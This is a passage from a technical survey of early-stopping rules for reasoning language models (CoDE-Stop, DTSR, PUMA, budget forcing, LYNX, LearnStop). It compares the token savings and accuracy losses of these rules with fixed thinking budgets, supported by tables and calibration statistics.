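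The quantity $2c_i - c_{i-1}$ is what confidence would be at the next checkpoint if its latest change repeated. A checkpoint where confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6 projects to 0.4 and counts as bad, while one where it rises from 0.4 to 0.6 projects to 0.8 and does not. Earlier bad checkpoints get more weight. At token 8,000, a bad checkpoint at token 1,000 contributes 3.1 to $D_k$, and one at token 8,000 contributes 1. The trace ends when $D_k$ passes a second threshold.

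CoDE-Stop used 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full reasoning, with a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than earlier rules. However, much of the degeneration score comes from trace length, since the contribution of the checkpoint at token 1,000 would grow to 3.8 by token 16,000 even if nothing else went wrong. When Hosseini and colleagues removed this growth by rescaling the weights to sum to one, the savings almost disappeared. Adding a plain limit of 40 steps to DEER also shortened wrong traces, though less than CoDE-Stop did at the same accuracy. CoDE-Stop's second threshold has to be scaled to the average trace length on each benchmark, so an operator needs to know roughly how long traces usually are.

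The first exit is used to return an answer that looks reliable, and the second to abandon a question when more reasoning looks unlikely to help.

Another rule stops the model when it detects a sudden jump in the probability of an answer. *Confidence Leaps in LLM Reasoning* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) finds that this probability often jumps sharply instead of growing gradually, much as Scalena and colleagues found at the commitment boundary. EAT would wait for several paragraphs with little change after the jump before stopping.

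### Self-assessment

All these scores require an answer short enough to extract and compare, so they can't be used for essays and are difficult to use for long programs. DTSR, the method of Xiang and colleagues, instead has the model rate directly, from 0 to 100, how sufficient its reasoning so far is to reach the answer. The checks occur at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", at least 64 tokens apart. For each check, the software opens a new prompt containing the question and the reasoning so far.

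The reasoning stops only when the score reaches 100. In one programming example, the successive scores were 50, 90 and 100, and the response took 824 tokens instead of 10,596. Lower thresholds substantially reduced accuracy on MATH-500, so a score of 90 doesn't mean the model has a 90% chance of being right.

On five benchmarks, DTSR shortened the output of three Qwen3 models by 28.9% to 34.9%. Average accuracy changed by −0.9 points for the 8B model, +0.4 for the 14B and −0.1 for the 32B. On programming problems, where confidence in a short answer helps little, DTSR saved more than half the tokens with a small loss of accuracy.

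The separate prompt seems to matter. When Xiang and colleagues asked the same question inside the trace, the 14B model scored 94.2% on MATH-500 and used 3,254 tokens. With the separate prompt, it scored 95.0% and used 2,247 tokens. The accuracy gain is only about four problems out of 500, but the model used about 31% fewer tokens. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the model judges reasoning better when it reads the reasoning as someone else's. Part of the difference might also arise because a rating inside the trace follows thousands of tokens of reasoning text, where a bare number is an unusual continuation.

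### When the first exit is wrong

Min and colleagues tested the two most common signals, confidence and stability, on finished traces. They took a trial answer after every reasoning step and found the first point where confidence passed 0.95 and the first point where three trial answers in a row agreed. Across five models and five benchmarks, the answer at that point was wrong in 44% of cases for confidence and 64% for stability.

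Those figures alone don't show how much harm stopping would do, because full reasoning also gets many of these questions wrong. The next table compares the error rates for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Benchmark | Full trace wrong | First confident answer wrong | First stable answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 10.0% | 31.9% | 36.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 76.9% |
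| AIME 2025 | 56.7% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 42.4% | 59.3% | 67.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 38.4% | 67.2% |

On MATH-500, stopping at the first confident answer would clearly have lowered accuracy. On AIME 2024, the first confident answer and the full trace were wrong equally often, and on GPQA-Diamond the first confident answer was wrong less often. The columns aren't fully comparable, because the last two count only traces in which the signal appeared. Traces that never reached a confident answer probably come from hard problems, and they count only in the full-trace column.

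A better test follows the same trace to its end. When the answer at the first confident exit was wrong, full reasoning reached the right answer in 42.4% of cases. For exits based on stability, the share was 54.8%. In the remaining cases, the full trace also ended with a wrong answer, so exiting early saved tokens without losing a correct answer.

Multiplying the two sets of figures suggests that about 19% of first confident exits and 35% of first stable exits would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This estimate is rough, partly because the averages may weight the benchmarks differently. It also leaves out traces in which the early answer was right and the final one wrong. Early exits could do the most harm to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the most accurate of the models, because its full traces later corrected 57.4% of wrong confident exits and 66.0% of wrong stable ones.

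The stability result is also relevant to Fu and colleagues' proof. In more than half of the wrong stable exits, the model's final answer would have differed from the one it repeated, so three matching answers were far from enough to show that the model had settled on an answer.

These error rates are for each signal used alone and checked at every step. Complete rules can do much better. On MATH-500, with the same 7B model, DEER answered 90.6% of questions correctly and Dynasor 84.2%. Liu and Wang's rule, which stops when consecutive trial answers agree, got 61.8%, close to what one would expect from the table's figures for stability. DEER checks only at certain words, and Dynasor ignores answers that contain signs of hesitation, which may explain part of the difference. A model can also continue reasoning after an exit and correct itself in the response.

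Min and colleagues tried stricter thresholds, but none was both safe and efficient. They tested the 7B model on OlympiadBench and GPQA-Diamond, with confidence thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 and with exits after one to eight identical answers. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the confidence thresholds that lowered the rate of wrong exits saved few tokens.

### Waiting for redundant steps

Min and colleagues argue that a trial answer can look ready while the reasoning is still making progress. Their method, PUMA, therefore considers stopping only when the model has begun to repeat itself. It divides the trace into steps of roughly a paragraph, and a small embedding model $f$ turns each step $r_t$ into a vector. PUMA marks a step as redundant when its vector is similar enough to the previous step's:

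$$\cos\bigl(f(r_{t-1}), f(r_t)\bigr) > 0.35$$

General-purpose embeddings mostly capture topic, but a step can make progress without changing topic. Min and colleagues therefore trained their embeddings on pairs of steps that another language model had labelled as new or redundant, and on new steps that a language model had rewritten to add nothing. In their tests, redundant pairs had an average similarity of 0.333, below the detector's threshold, so it probably misses many redundant steps, though a miss only delays the exit.

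A redundant step leads to a trial answer $A_1$ with confidence $C_1$, and the next redundant step to a second answer $A_2$ with confidence $C_2$. The reasoning ends if

$$C_1 > 0.98, \qquad A_2 = A_1, \qquad C_2 \ge C_1 - 0.03.$$

PUMA stops if the two trial answers are both 109, with confidences of 0.99 and 0.97, but continues if the second confidence is 0.95. A fallback called the *loop breaker* handles long, repetitive traces that don't meet these conditions. After 50 steps, it can end the trace following a run of redundant steps, as long as an earlier trial answer reached a confidence of 0.8.

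Across all five models and benchmarks, PUMA saved 26.2% of the tokens on average, with no loss in average accuracy. The next table compares it with the two older rules on three of the models. The token counts include the trial answers.

| Rule | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Nemotron-Nano-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 58.0% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
| Dynasor | 45.9%, 36.6% saved | 58.3%, 4.7% more tokens | 79.7%, 3.0% saved |
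| DEER | 57.9%, 21.5% saved | 61.2%, 30.7% more tokens | 81.3%, 22.4% saved |
| PUMA | 60.2%, 35.6% saved | 64.7%, 20.1% saved | 82.5%, 28.2% saved |

PUMA's apparent gains in accuracy come mostly from how the benchmarks are averaged. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so the 30 problems of AIME 2024 count as much as the 500 of MATH-500. For the 7B model, three more correct answers on AIME 2024 account for 2.0 of the 2.2 points gained. On the larger benchmarks, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, PUMA lowered the accuracy of all three models by 0.2 to 2.7 points. These results are still good given the tokens saved, but they don't show that stopping early makes these models more accurate.

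The table also shows that frequent checks can add many tokens. A ten-token trial answer every 64 tokens adds about 16% to the length, and checks add much more if the model writes a long trial answer or rarely becomes confident enough to stop. With the Nemotron model on GPQA-Diamond, DEER used about four times as many tokens as full reasoning.

Saving tokens doesn't always save time. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, responses took 3.1 seconds with full traces, 4.2 with DEER and 1.9 with DTSR, even though DEER's traces were much shorter than the full ones. Part of DEER's delay came from the implementation, which made all questions in a batch wait for each other. Yang and colleagues report that their parallel version, which evaluates trial answers while the reasoning continues, is faster. The best rule therefore depends partly on the questions and the serving system, and Dong and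 colleagues propose choosing it on that basis.

PUMA runs fewer checks because of its redundancy detector. Without the detector, it would take 3.3 times as many trial answers, and the 7B model's accuracy would fall by 4.1 points. Some of that accuracy benefit may come simply from checking less often, because every check is another chance to accept a wrong answer. Checking equally often at random steps would show how much comes from detecting redundancy. Removing the requirement of high confidence lowered accuracy even more, by 6.5 points. Redundancy doesn't replace confidence in the answer, because a model may repeat itself when it is stuck as well as when it has finished.

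PUMA's two exits separate these cases fairly well. When the confidence and agreement conditions ended the reasoning, both PUMA and the full trace were right in 69% to 72% of cases. When the loop breaker ended it, both were wrong in 53% to 68% of cases, so most of the traces it cut short would have failed anyway.

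## What a model does after its thinking is cut off

Inserting the end-of-thinking token saves tokens only if the reasoning really ends there, and in some models it often doesn't.

### Ways of imposing a stop

The simplest method is to append the end-of-thinking token and let the model continue, as *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes for NVIDIA's models. Software can also force the model to generate that token, as in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), by setting all other token scores to $-\infty$ when the budget runs out, which gives the end-of-thinking token a probability of 1.

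Cutting off thinking at an exact token count can stop the model in the middle of a sentence. The software for the model in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) therefore waits for the next line break before ending the thinking. If no line break comes within 500 tokens, it forces the end-of-thinking token.

Other developers put a sentence before the token. *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives Qwen3's sentence, which includes the words "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now". It is in the first person, so it reads as the model's own decision to stop. *REChart* (2026), a study of chart editing, uses a similar message that begins "Time is up."

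Operators can also add text after the token, as researchers do when they collect trial answers. NVIDIA's documentation page *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* shows how to add "Final answer:" there.

### Budget forcing

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced *budget forcing* in *s1*, a method that can shorten or lengthen a reasoning trace. They produced s1-32B by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model. To shorten a trace, they appended the end-of-thinking token, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". To lengthen one, they blocked that token when the model was about to write it and appended "Wait" instead. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait" is appended, it counts again and finds three.

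Budget forcing raised s1-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.4 points. The improvement levelled off at about six uses of "Wait", and blocking the end of thinking too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that in s1's published outputs, accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth as the model switched back and forth between answers. For example, it solved one problem but not another with one "Wait", and the reverse with two. In repeated runs on AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B kept 98% to 99% of its answers after each "Wait", and its average accuracy was 77.8% with zero, one or two. Prolonging a trace after the answer has settled seems mostly to add unnecessary reasoning.

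Wu also tried to make models answer early by telling them in the system prompt to answer without reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasoned anyway, so Wu left it out of that experiment.

### A second end-of-thinking token

When NVIDIA's developers capped the thinking of Nemotron Nano 2, the model wrote longer responses, which seemed to make up for the lost thinking. With short budgets, it also often wrote a second end-of-thinking marker later. Both problems disappeared after they trained it on traces cut to between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, each followed by the original final answer. For a later model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports cutting 3% of the training traces at random lengths.

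*‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined the same behavior in four models from other developers. The models answered 2,087 questions from GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another mathematics competition) and GPQA-Diamond. Either DEER or Dynasor chose the exit point, the software inserted the end-of-thinking token, and the model wrote a response. The next table gives the share of outputs in which the model wrote a second end-of-thinking token itself, averaged over the five benchmarks.

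| Model | DEER | Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

Size alone can't explain these differences, because two of the models have 14 billion parameters and their rates are far apart. Training probably matters. Qwen3 was also trained to answer without thinking, which may help it here.

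The averages include traces that the models ended themselves, none of which had a second token. Among early exits alone, the rate for QwQ-32B with DEER was 45.6%. The rate also depended on how much of the trace the exit removed. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER on MATH-500, it was low when the exit removed less than a fifth and about 40% when the exit removed more than nine tenths.

The end-of-thinking token is the same input to the network whether the model generated it or software inserted it, so the difference in what the model does next must come from the surrounding text. Part of that difference comes from how far the reasoning had got. On MATH-500, QwQ-32B wrote a second end-of-thinking token after 76.6% of the DEER exits where the trial answer was wrong. The rate was about 35% where the trial answer was right, calculated from the paper's other counts, so an unfinished solution isn't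 the only cause.

### Continued reasoning or a long answer?

Koh and colleagues tested whether the text between the two tokens was just a wordy answer by splitting these responses at the last end-of-thinking token and comparing the two parts. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER on MATH-500, the first part had a median of 836 tokens and three uses of "Wait", and the second part had 405 tokens and none. On AIME 2024, the first part had 4,674 tokens and 22 uses of "Wait", and the second part had 463 tokens and none.

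DEER cuts the trace before the model has stated an answer, and the model then seems to keep reasoning until it has stated one. The prompt asked for answers in a box, a standard mathematical format. When this model stopped thinking in uninterrupted traces on MATH-500, it had just written a boxed answer in 78% of cases. In the affected outputs, no boxed answer came before the inserted token, but one came right before the second token in 93% of cases. This fits the causal study on LessWrong, in which an answer statement usually triggered the stop.

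Koh and colleagues also ran the same traces without an exit to see how many thinking tokens each exit had supposedly saved. Across 168 affected outputs, the number of tokens saved correlated with the length of the text before the second token at 0.67. The length of the text after the second token correlated with the length of the model's normal response at 0.71. Both figures pool five benchmarks of very different difficulty, and harder problems make all of these lengths greater, so the correlations within a single benchmark may be weaker. The correlation of 0.67 also doesn't mean that the model writes back every token the exit removed.

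Koh and colleagues call the behavior *spurious CoT termination*, where CoT stands for chain of thought.

### Raising attention to the inserted token

They suspected that the model pays too little attention to the inserted token. When the network processes token $i$, each attention head gives every earlier token $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

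The intervention adds a constant $\alpha$ to the score of the inserted token, in every layer and head, while the model writes its response. This multiplies the token's term in the formula by $e^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 4$, a token that had 1% of the attention gets about 36%.

In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER, the push lowered the rate of second tokens from 16.3% to 3.8% and shortened the average response from 1,252 tokens to 667. Applying it to the opening marker, or to a token ten positions before the exit, had no clear benefit, and applying it to the token just before the inserted one made the problem worse. Attention to the inserted token therefore affects whether the model moves on to its answer. This doesn't prove that a lack of attention caused the problem, since a strong enough push might override some other cause.

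DEER lowered the rate much less for QwQ-32B, from 33.9% to 28.0%. The model wrote a second token in 60.3% of cases even when its thinking block was empty. Koh and colleagues attribute this to a pattern learned in training.

They also tried methods that leave attention alone, using the same DEER exits. Full reasoning scored 76.9% on these benchmarks.

| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B after a DEER exit | Accuracy | Second token | Response length |
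|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-thinking token only | 73.3% | 16.3% | 1,252 |
| Extra attention, $\alpha = 4$ | 75.1% | 3.8% | 667 |
| Sentence announcing the final answer, then the token | 74.6% | 0.1% | 444 |
| Token, then the start of a boxed answer | 74.2% | 1.6% | 136 |
| Token, with a second one forbidden | 69.4% | 0.0% | 2,189 |

Adding a sentence similar to Qwen3's nearly eliminated the second token. Forbidding a second token made responses longer and less accurate, so the model seems to need that token to finish its ongoing reasoning.

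### Was the extra reasoning needed?

Average accuracy rose when R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's attention to the inserted token increased. On MATH-500, however, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% (from 91 correct answers to 79) for the 99 outputs that had contained a second token. The other 401 outputs gained 13 correct answers, so the total rose from 437 to 438.

Koh and colleagues attribute the lost answers mainly to where DEER stopped the thinking. They say that DEER removed reasoning the answer depended on, the model replaced it in the response, and the intervention then suppressed the replacement. This probably explains some of the 12 lost answers, but there are two other explanations.

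The intervention can cause the model to get stuck in a loop, which is a different failure from answering too soon. In one example, the model answered correctly in 2,370 tokens without the intervention. With extra attention, it repeated "Wait, let me continue" until it hit the limit of 8,192 tokens, and never answered.

Because of how the outputs were grouped, almost any change to how the model writes would also tend to lower accuracy in the affected group and raise it in the supposedly unaffected group. A model that writes a second token has usually just reached an answer, so the affected group started out with high accuracy. The supposedly unaffected group included responses that kept reasoning until they ran out of room and never wrote a second token. Counting only those that contained "Wait", there were 41 such responses across the five benchmarks.

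The boxed-answer prompt left the model almost no room to reason, yet accuracy on MATH-500 was 89.0% with an average response of 55 tokens, compared with 87.4% and 835 tokens for the inserted token alone. So most of the continued reasoning was probably as unnecessary as the part of the trace that DEER had removed. A minority of problems may still have needed it, since full reasoning scored 91.4%. The size of that minority is unclear because the paper doesn't report the prompt's accuracy on the 99 affected outputs alone.

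Reasoning in the response matters more when the model hasn't produced a thinking trace first. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched thinking off in five models and gave them open-ended questions. Strict instructions to write only the answer raised the share of answer-only responses from near zero to roughly 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points.

### Counting the response

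If a model can carry on reasoning in its response, the number of thinking tokens saved says little about the computation saved. Let $R$ and $A$ be the lengths of the trace and the response under full reasoning, $R'$ and $A'$ their lengths with an early exit, and $P$ the tokens that the exit rule spends on trial answers. The saving is

$$1 - \frac{R' + P + A'}{R + A}.$$

Koh and colleagues report the average lengths of traces and responses, which give the following savings before any trial answers.

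| Model and rule | Thinking tokens saved | All tokens saved | Accuracy: full reasoning, early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DEER | 26% | 19% | 51.7%, 42.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Dynasor | 48% | 36% | 51.7%, 43.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, DEER | 32% | 26% | 83.5%, 82.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, Dynasor | 64% | 40% | 83.5%, 73.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, DEER | 22% | 4% | 76.9%, 73.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Dynasor | 45% | 14% | 76.9%, 74.0% |
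| QwQ-32B, DEER | 44% | 9% | 83.1%, 83.2% |
| QwQ-32B, Dynasor | 57% | 25% | 83.1%, 84.2% |

For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER, the 4% saving is only 189 tokens per question. DEER could generate up to ten trial answers per question, each up to 30 tokens long on MATH-500, and those could use up much of the saving.

The table slightly understates the savings from the early exits, because these runs allowed longer responses than the rules' original settings do. With the original settings, Dynasor's total saving on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B would be about 17% instead of 14%.

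Responses can grow much longer even when the model rarely writes a second end-of-thinking token, so counting those tokens doesn't replace counting response tokens. Qwen3-14B with Dynasor wrote one in under 3% of cases, yet its average response grew from 822 tokens to 1,786. The extreme case is QwQ-32B with an empty thinking block, which used no thinking tokens but averaged 4,794 response tokens, only 13% fewer than the trace and response together under full reasoning.

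The wording used to stop the thinking can matter as much as the rule that decides when to stop. When Koh and colleagues added a sentence announcing the final answer, the same DEER exits on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B saved 21% of all tokens instead of 4%, and accuracy was 1.3 points higher.

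## Learned stopping rules and the comparison with a fixed budget

Most exit rules based on trial answers use one or two signals and stop at hand-chosen thresholds. A learned stopping rule learns from labelled questions how to weigh its signals. A fixed budget is an alternative that needs no training.

### Inputs, labels and a threshold

To train a stopping rule, researchers collect reasoning traces on questions with known answers and pick points in each trace where the model could stop. At each point they record inputs, such as hidden states or features of the trial answer, and attach a label, "stop" or "continue". A classifier learns to turn the inputs into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers set a threshold for this score using a separate set of questions. On a new question, the model stops at the first point where the score passes the threshold.

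*LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) trains such a rule on hidden states. The model can stop only at the words "hmm", "wait" and "alternatively". To label the training data, Akgül and colleagues cut each trace just before every such word, made the model answer, and recorded whether the answer was correct. This needs only an answer key, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a second language model to extract and judge answers. The probe takes the hidden states of two middle layers and the last layer, joined into one vector. For each model, Akgül and colleagues trained the probe on 1,400 to 2,800 problems in the MATH data set, then used it unchanged on every benchmark.

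The setting $c$ controls how cautious LYNX is. The next table shows results on QwQ-32B for LYNX at $c = 0.95$ and for DEER, which reads confidence from trial answers. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Benchmark | Full trace | DEER | LYNX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.2% | 94.3%, 36% saved | 93.7%, 26% saved |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 90.6%, 22% saved | 90.8%, 22% saved |
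| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 60.0%, 3% saved | 63.3%, 19% saved |
| CommonsenseQA | 84.6% | 84.9%, 39% saved | 84.9%, 25% saved |

For this model, the trained rule, LYNX, is about as good as the untrained one, DEER. DEER did better on GSM8K, while LYNX solved one more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and had the larger saving there. LYNX's transfer to CommonsenseQA is more impressive, because its probe was trained only on mathematics.

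LYNX looks much better on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where it raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 68.0% to 76.2%. That is a gain of 8.2 points, or about 12% in relative terms, which the abstract reports as "up to 12 points". Some of the gain probably comes from traces that would otherwise have hit the tests' 13,000-token cap on reasoning. In one example, a model looped until it reached its limit without answering. With LYNX, it stopped at the 24th cue word and answered correctly after 2,543 tokens.

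Akgül and colleagues also claim a statistical guarantee on premature exits, which is harder to assess. They say that a higher $c$ makes exits more cautious, and their results agree. But their printed formulas imply the opposite, because the threshold gets easier to pass as $c$ rises. Their worked example seems to use a different rule, which exits only when the score is high enough to rule out the label "continue". Under either rule, the calibration treats each cue word, rather than each question, as one sample, so a trace with many cue words has many chances to exit wrongly. If ten cue words each carried an independent 5% chance of a wrong exit, about 40% of such traces would stop too early.

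### What counts as a good place to stop

Other learned rules use different labels or signals. Thought Calibration (2025) trains linear probes to predict whether the model's current answer will be its final one, according to *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026). TERMINATOR (2026) also uses hidden states. Dong and colleagues describe its target as the point where the trace first contains the final answer. SpecExit takes its signals from a draft model, a small model that proposes tokens for the large one to check.

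Dong and colleagues' own rule, LearnStop, uses the label "stopping loses nothing", which applies to a point if the trial answer is correct or the full trace would end in a wrong answer. The next table shows where three of these labels disagree.

| Trial answer | Answer after full trace | "Correct" (LYNX) | "Same as final" (Thought Calibration) | "Loses nothing" (LearnStop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
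| right | right | stop | stop | stop |
| right | wrong | stop | continue | stop |
| wrong | right | continue | continue | continue |
| wrong | same wrong answer | continue | stop | stop |
| wrong | different wrong answer | continue | continue | stop |

The last two rows matter most in practice. A classifier trained on correctness learns to let the model keep reasoning on questions it will get wrong no matter how long it reasons.

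LearnStop takes a trial answer at up to 14 checkpoints, from 0 to 12,288 tokens, and computes eight features at each:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Position | logarithm of the tokens so far; number of the checkpoint |
| Confidence | mean log-probability of the trial answer's tokens; their mean entropy |
| Stability | whether the answer repeats the previous one; length of the current run of identical answers; share of trial answers so far that agree with it |
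| Wording | how often words such as "wait" occur in the trace so far |

In the trace about Allen's age, for example, the answer at token 768 repeats the previous one, which makes a run of two, and agrees with two of the six trial answers so far. A logistic regression turns the eight numbers into a probability that stopping is safe. The regression doesn't need hidden states, so it can work with any model that exposes its reasoning and its token probabilities.

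### From lost questions to lost accuracy

Let $F = 1$ if full reasoning answers a question correctly, and let $C = 1$ if the early exit does. The lost-correct risk is $R = \Pr(F=1, C=0)$. Each accuracy includes the questions that both get right, so these cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{full}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{exit}} = \Pr(F=1, C=0) - \Pr(F=0, C=1) \le R$$

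Suppose that out of 100 questions, an exit rule gets four wrong that further reasoning would have got right, and one right that further reasoning would have got wrong. The risk is 4% because it includes only the four losses, while accuracy drops by three points because the gain offsets one of them. Limiting the risk to 5% therefore limits the drop in accuracy to at most five points.

An operator can measure the risk only on a sample, and a rule may do well on a small sample by luck. Dong and colleagues deal with this using *Learn-then-Test*, a statistical procedure that treats every candidate threshold as unsafe until the sample shows otherwise. If a candidate loses $k$ of $n$ calibration questions, its p-value is the probability of seeing so few losses when the true risk equals the limit $\alpha$:

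$$p = \Pr[\text{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le k]$$

The candidate passes if $p$ is no greater than a chosen error level. With 99 calibration questions, a risk limit of 5% and an error level of 5%, the results are:

| Questions lost out of 99 | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | passes |
| 1 | 0.039 | passes |
| 2 | 0.122 | fails |

A candidate that loses two of 99 questions fails, even though that is only about 2%, because a rule with a true risk of 5% would lose two or fewer 12% of the time. With fewer than 59 questions, even a candidate that loses none fails.

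LearnStop has 101 candidate thresholds, and testing them all separately would give unsafe ones many chances to pass by luck. Dong and colleagues therefore start with the most cautious threshold, move toward the most aggressive, and stop testing at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Of the thresholds that pass, they use the one that uses the least compute on the calibration questions.

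The choice of test makes a large difference with samples this small. When Dong and colleagues replaced the exact binomial calculation with Hoeffding's inequality, a looser bound, LearnStop's average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%.

### Fifteen comparisons with a static budget

Dong and colleagues applied the same test to static budgets, spaced 128 tokens apart up to 1,024 tokens and 256 apart beyond that. For each of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, they compared the smallest budget that passed with the passing LearnStop threshold that used the fewest tokens. The results are averages over 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves.

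The benchmarks include AQuA, a set of multiple-choice math word problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each cell gives the tokens saved by the static budget, then by LearnStop.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.1%, 45.7% | 33.6%, 50.6% | 16.5%, 8.2% | 1.3%, 0.0% |
| MATH-500 | 13.7%, 25.2% | 18.3%, 28.7% | 22.9%, 18.8% | 21.2%, 14.9% |
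| MMLU-Pro | 31.1%, 26.0% | 33.4%, 19.2% | 24.2%, 19.8% | 30.2%, 23.9% |
| AQuA | 18.7%, 29.1% | – | – | – |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.0%, 11.0% | 4.7%, 19.2% | – | – |

On average, the static budget saved 20.5% and LearnStop 22.7%. LearnStop led by 10.4 to 17.0 points on GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models, and trailed by 4.4 to 14.3 points on MMLU-Pro. The lead on mathematics is the more reliable result. When Dong and colleagues generated new traces with two other random seeds, LearnStop still led by 15.7 to 19.4 points on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, but on MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B it ranged from 5.2 points behind to 3.4 points ahead.

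The two R1 models save little on GSM8K because they write fewer than 200 thinking tokens and work out the solution in the response. The table counts a short trial answer at the end of the trace as the result of full reasoning. If the model's own response is counted instead, LearnStop overtakes the static budget in both cases.

A model that rarely makes mistakes can make many more of them and still stay within the 5% limit. On GSM8K, LearnStop lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 96.8% to 93.9%, nearly doubling its error rate. The static budget lowered accuracy to 93.8% and saved far fewer tokens.

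Rules based on a single signal did worse than both. Dong and colleagues tested four signals from trial answers: confidence, entropy, a jump in confidence, and agreement between successive answers. They certified the four types of rule together and used the calibration questions to choose the best one, which saved less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 cases. Trial answers added only 0.8% to 7.2% to the reasoning tokens, so these extra tokens can't explain the result. If a signal sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer, the rule needs a very cautious threshold to meet a 5% limit, so it stops few traces early. Testing four families of rules at once also makes each test stricter.

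Dong and colleagues reimplemented these signals, so their results can't be used to rank the original systems, some of which add further conditions. But the results do affect how to interpret savings such as DEER's, because a 20% saving compared with full reasoning may be no better than what a single well-chosen cap would give.

### When a single cap is enough

A static budget has an advantage on questions that the model gets wrong even with full reasoning. It cuts every trace that runs past the limit, and cutting these traces can't lose a correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, models using full reasoning got 18% to 41% of questions wrong, depending on the model, and those questions contributed 12 to 20 points to the static budget's saving. With Qwen3 on GSM8K and MATH-500, only 3% to 8% of answers were wrong.

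This explanation alone doesn't account for GPQA-Diamond, where full reasoning got 37% to 38% of questions wrong, yet LearnStop saved more than a static budget. This is probably because some correct answers come very late. Among questions that full reasoning answered correctly, the slowest tenth settled only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 3,100 on MMLU-Pro with the same models. A static budget has to be long enough for most of these slow traces, while LearnStop can stop the others sooner.

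LearnStop's advantage on Qwen3 mathematics comes from combining signals. Removing the confidence features cut its average saving there by 9.7 points. On MMLU-Pro, removing them raised the saving for all four models, by 1.1 to 7.2 points. For three of those models, a classifier that used only the position in the trace, which is in effect a static budget, saved at least as much as the full one.

The training label also had a large effect. When Dong and colleagues trained the same classifier to predict whether the trial answer was correct, its saving on Qwen3 mathematics dropped by 3.6 to 9.7 points. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MMLU-Pro, where full reasoning is wrong 40% of the time, the saving fell from 23.9% to 7.6%. The correctness label did better than the "loses nothing" label in three of the 15 cases. LYNX was trained on correctness and might save more on hard questions with the "loses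 nothing" label, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Which policy is better also depends on how much risk an operator accepts. In eight of the 15 cases, the better policy changed at least once as the risk limit rose from 5% to 20%. With Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, LearnStop went from 14.6 points ahead to 3.6 points behind.

Dong and colleagues therefore suggest testing both policies on the operator's own questions and using whichever passes and saves the most. This saved 23.7% on average, slightly more than using either policy everywhere. It did badly only with Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, where it saved 7.6%, compared with 19.2% for LearnStop alone. Testing both kinds of policy halves the error level for each, to 2.5%, and with 99 calibration questions, a candidate that loses one question then no longer passes.

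A learned rule also needs training questions, though sometimes not many. When LearnStop was trained on 50 questions instead of 500, it kept 15.0 points of its 17.0-point lead with Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, but only 4.3 of 11.5 points with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500.

### Stopping on hidden states alone

If hidden states contain information about correctness, a stopping rule that uses them could work without generating trial answers before it stops. Dong and colleagues tested such a rule, HiddenStop, on Qwen3-8B. HiddenStop applies logistic regression to one layer's hidden state at each checkpoint and uses the same label and certification as LearnStop.

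| Benchmark | Static budget | LearnStop | HiddenStop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 13.7% | 25.2% | 14.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1% | 26.0% | 18.9% |

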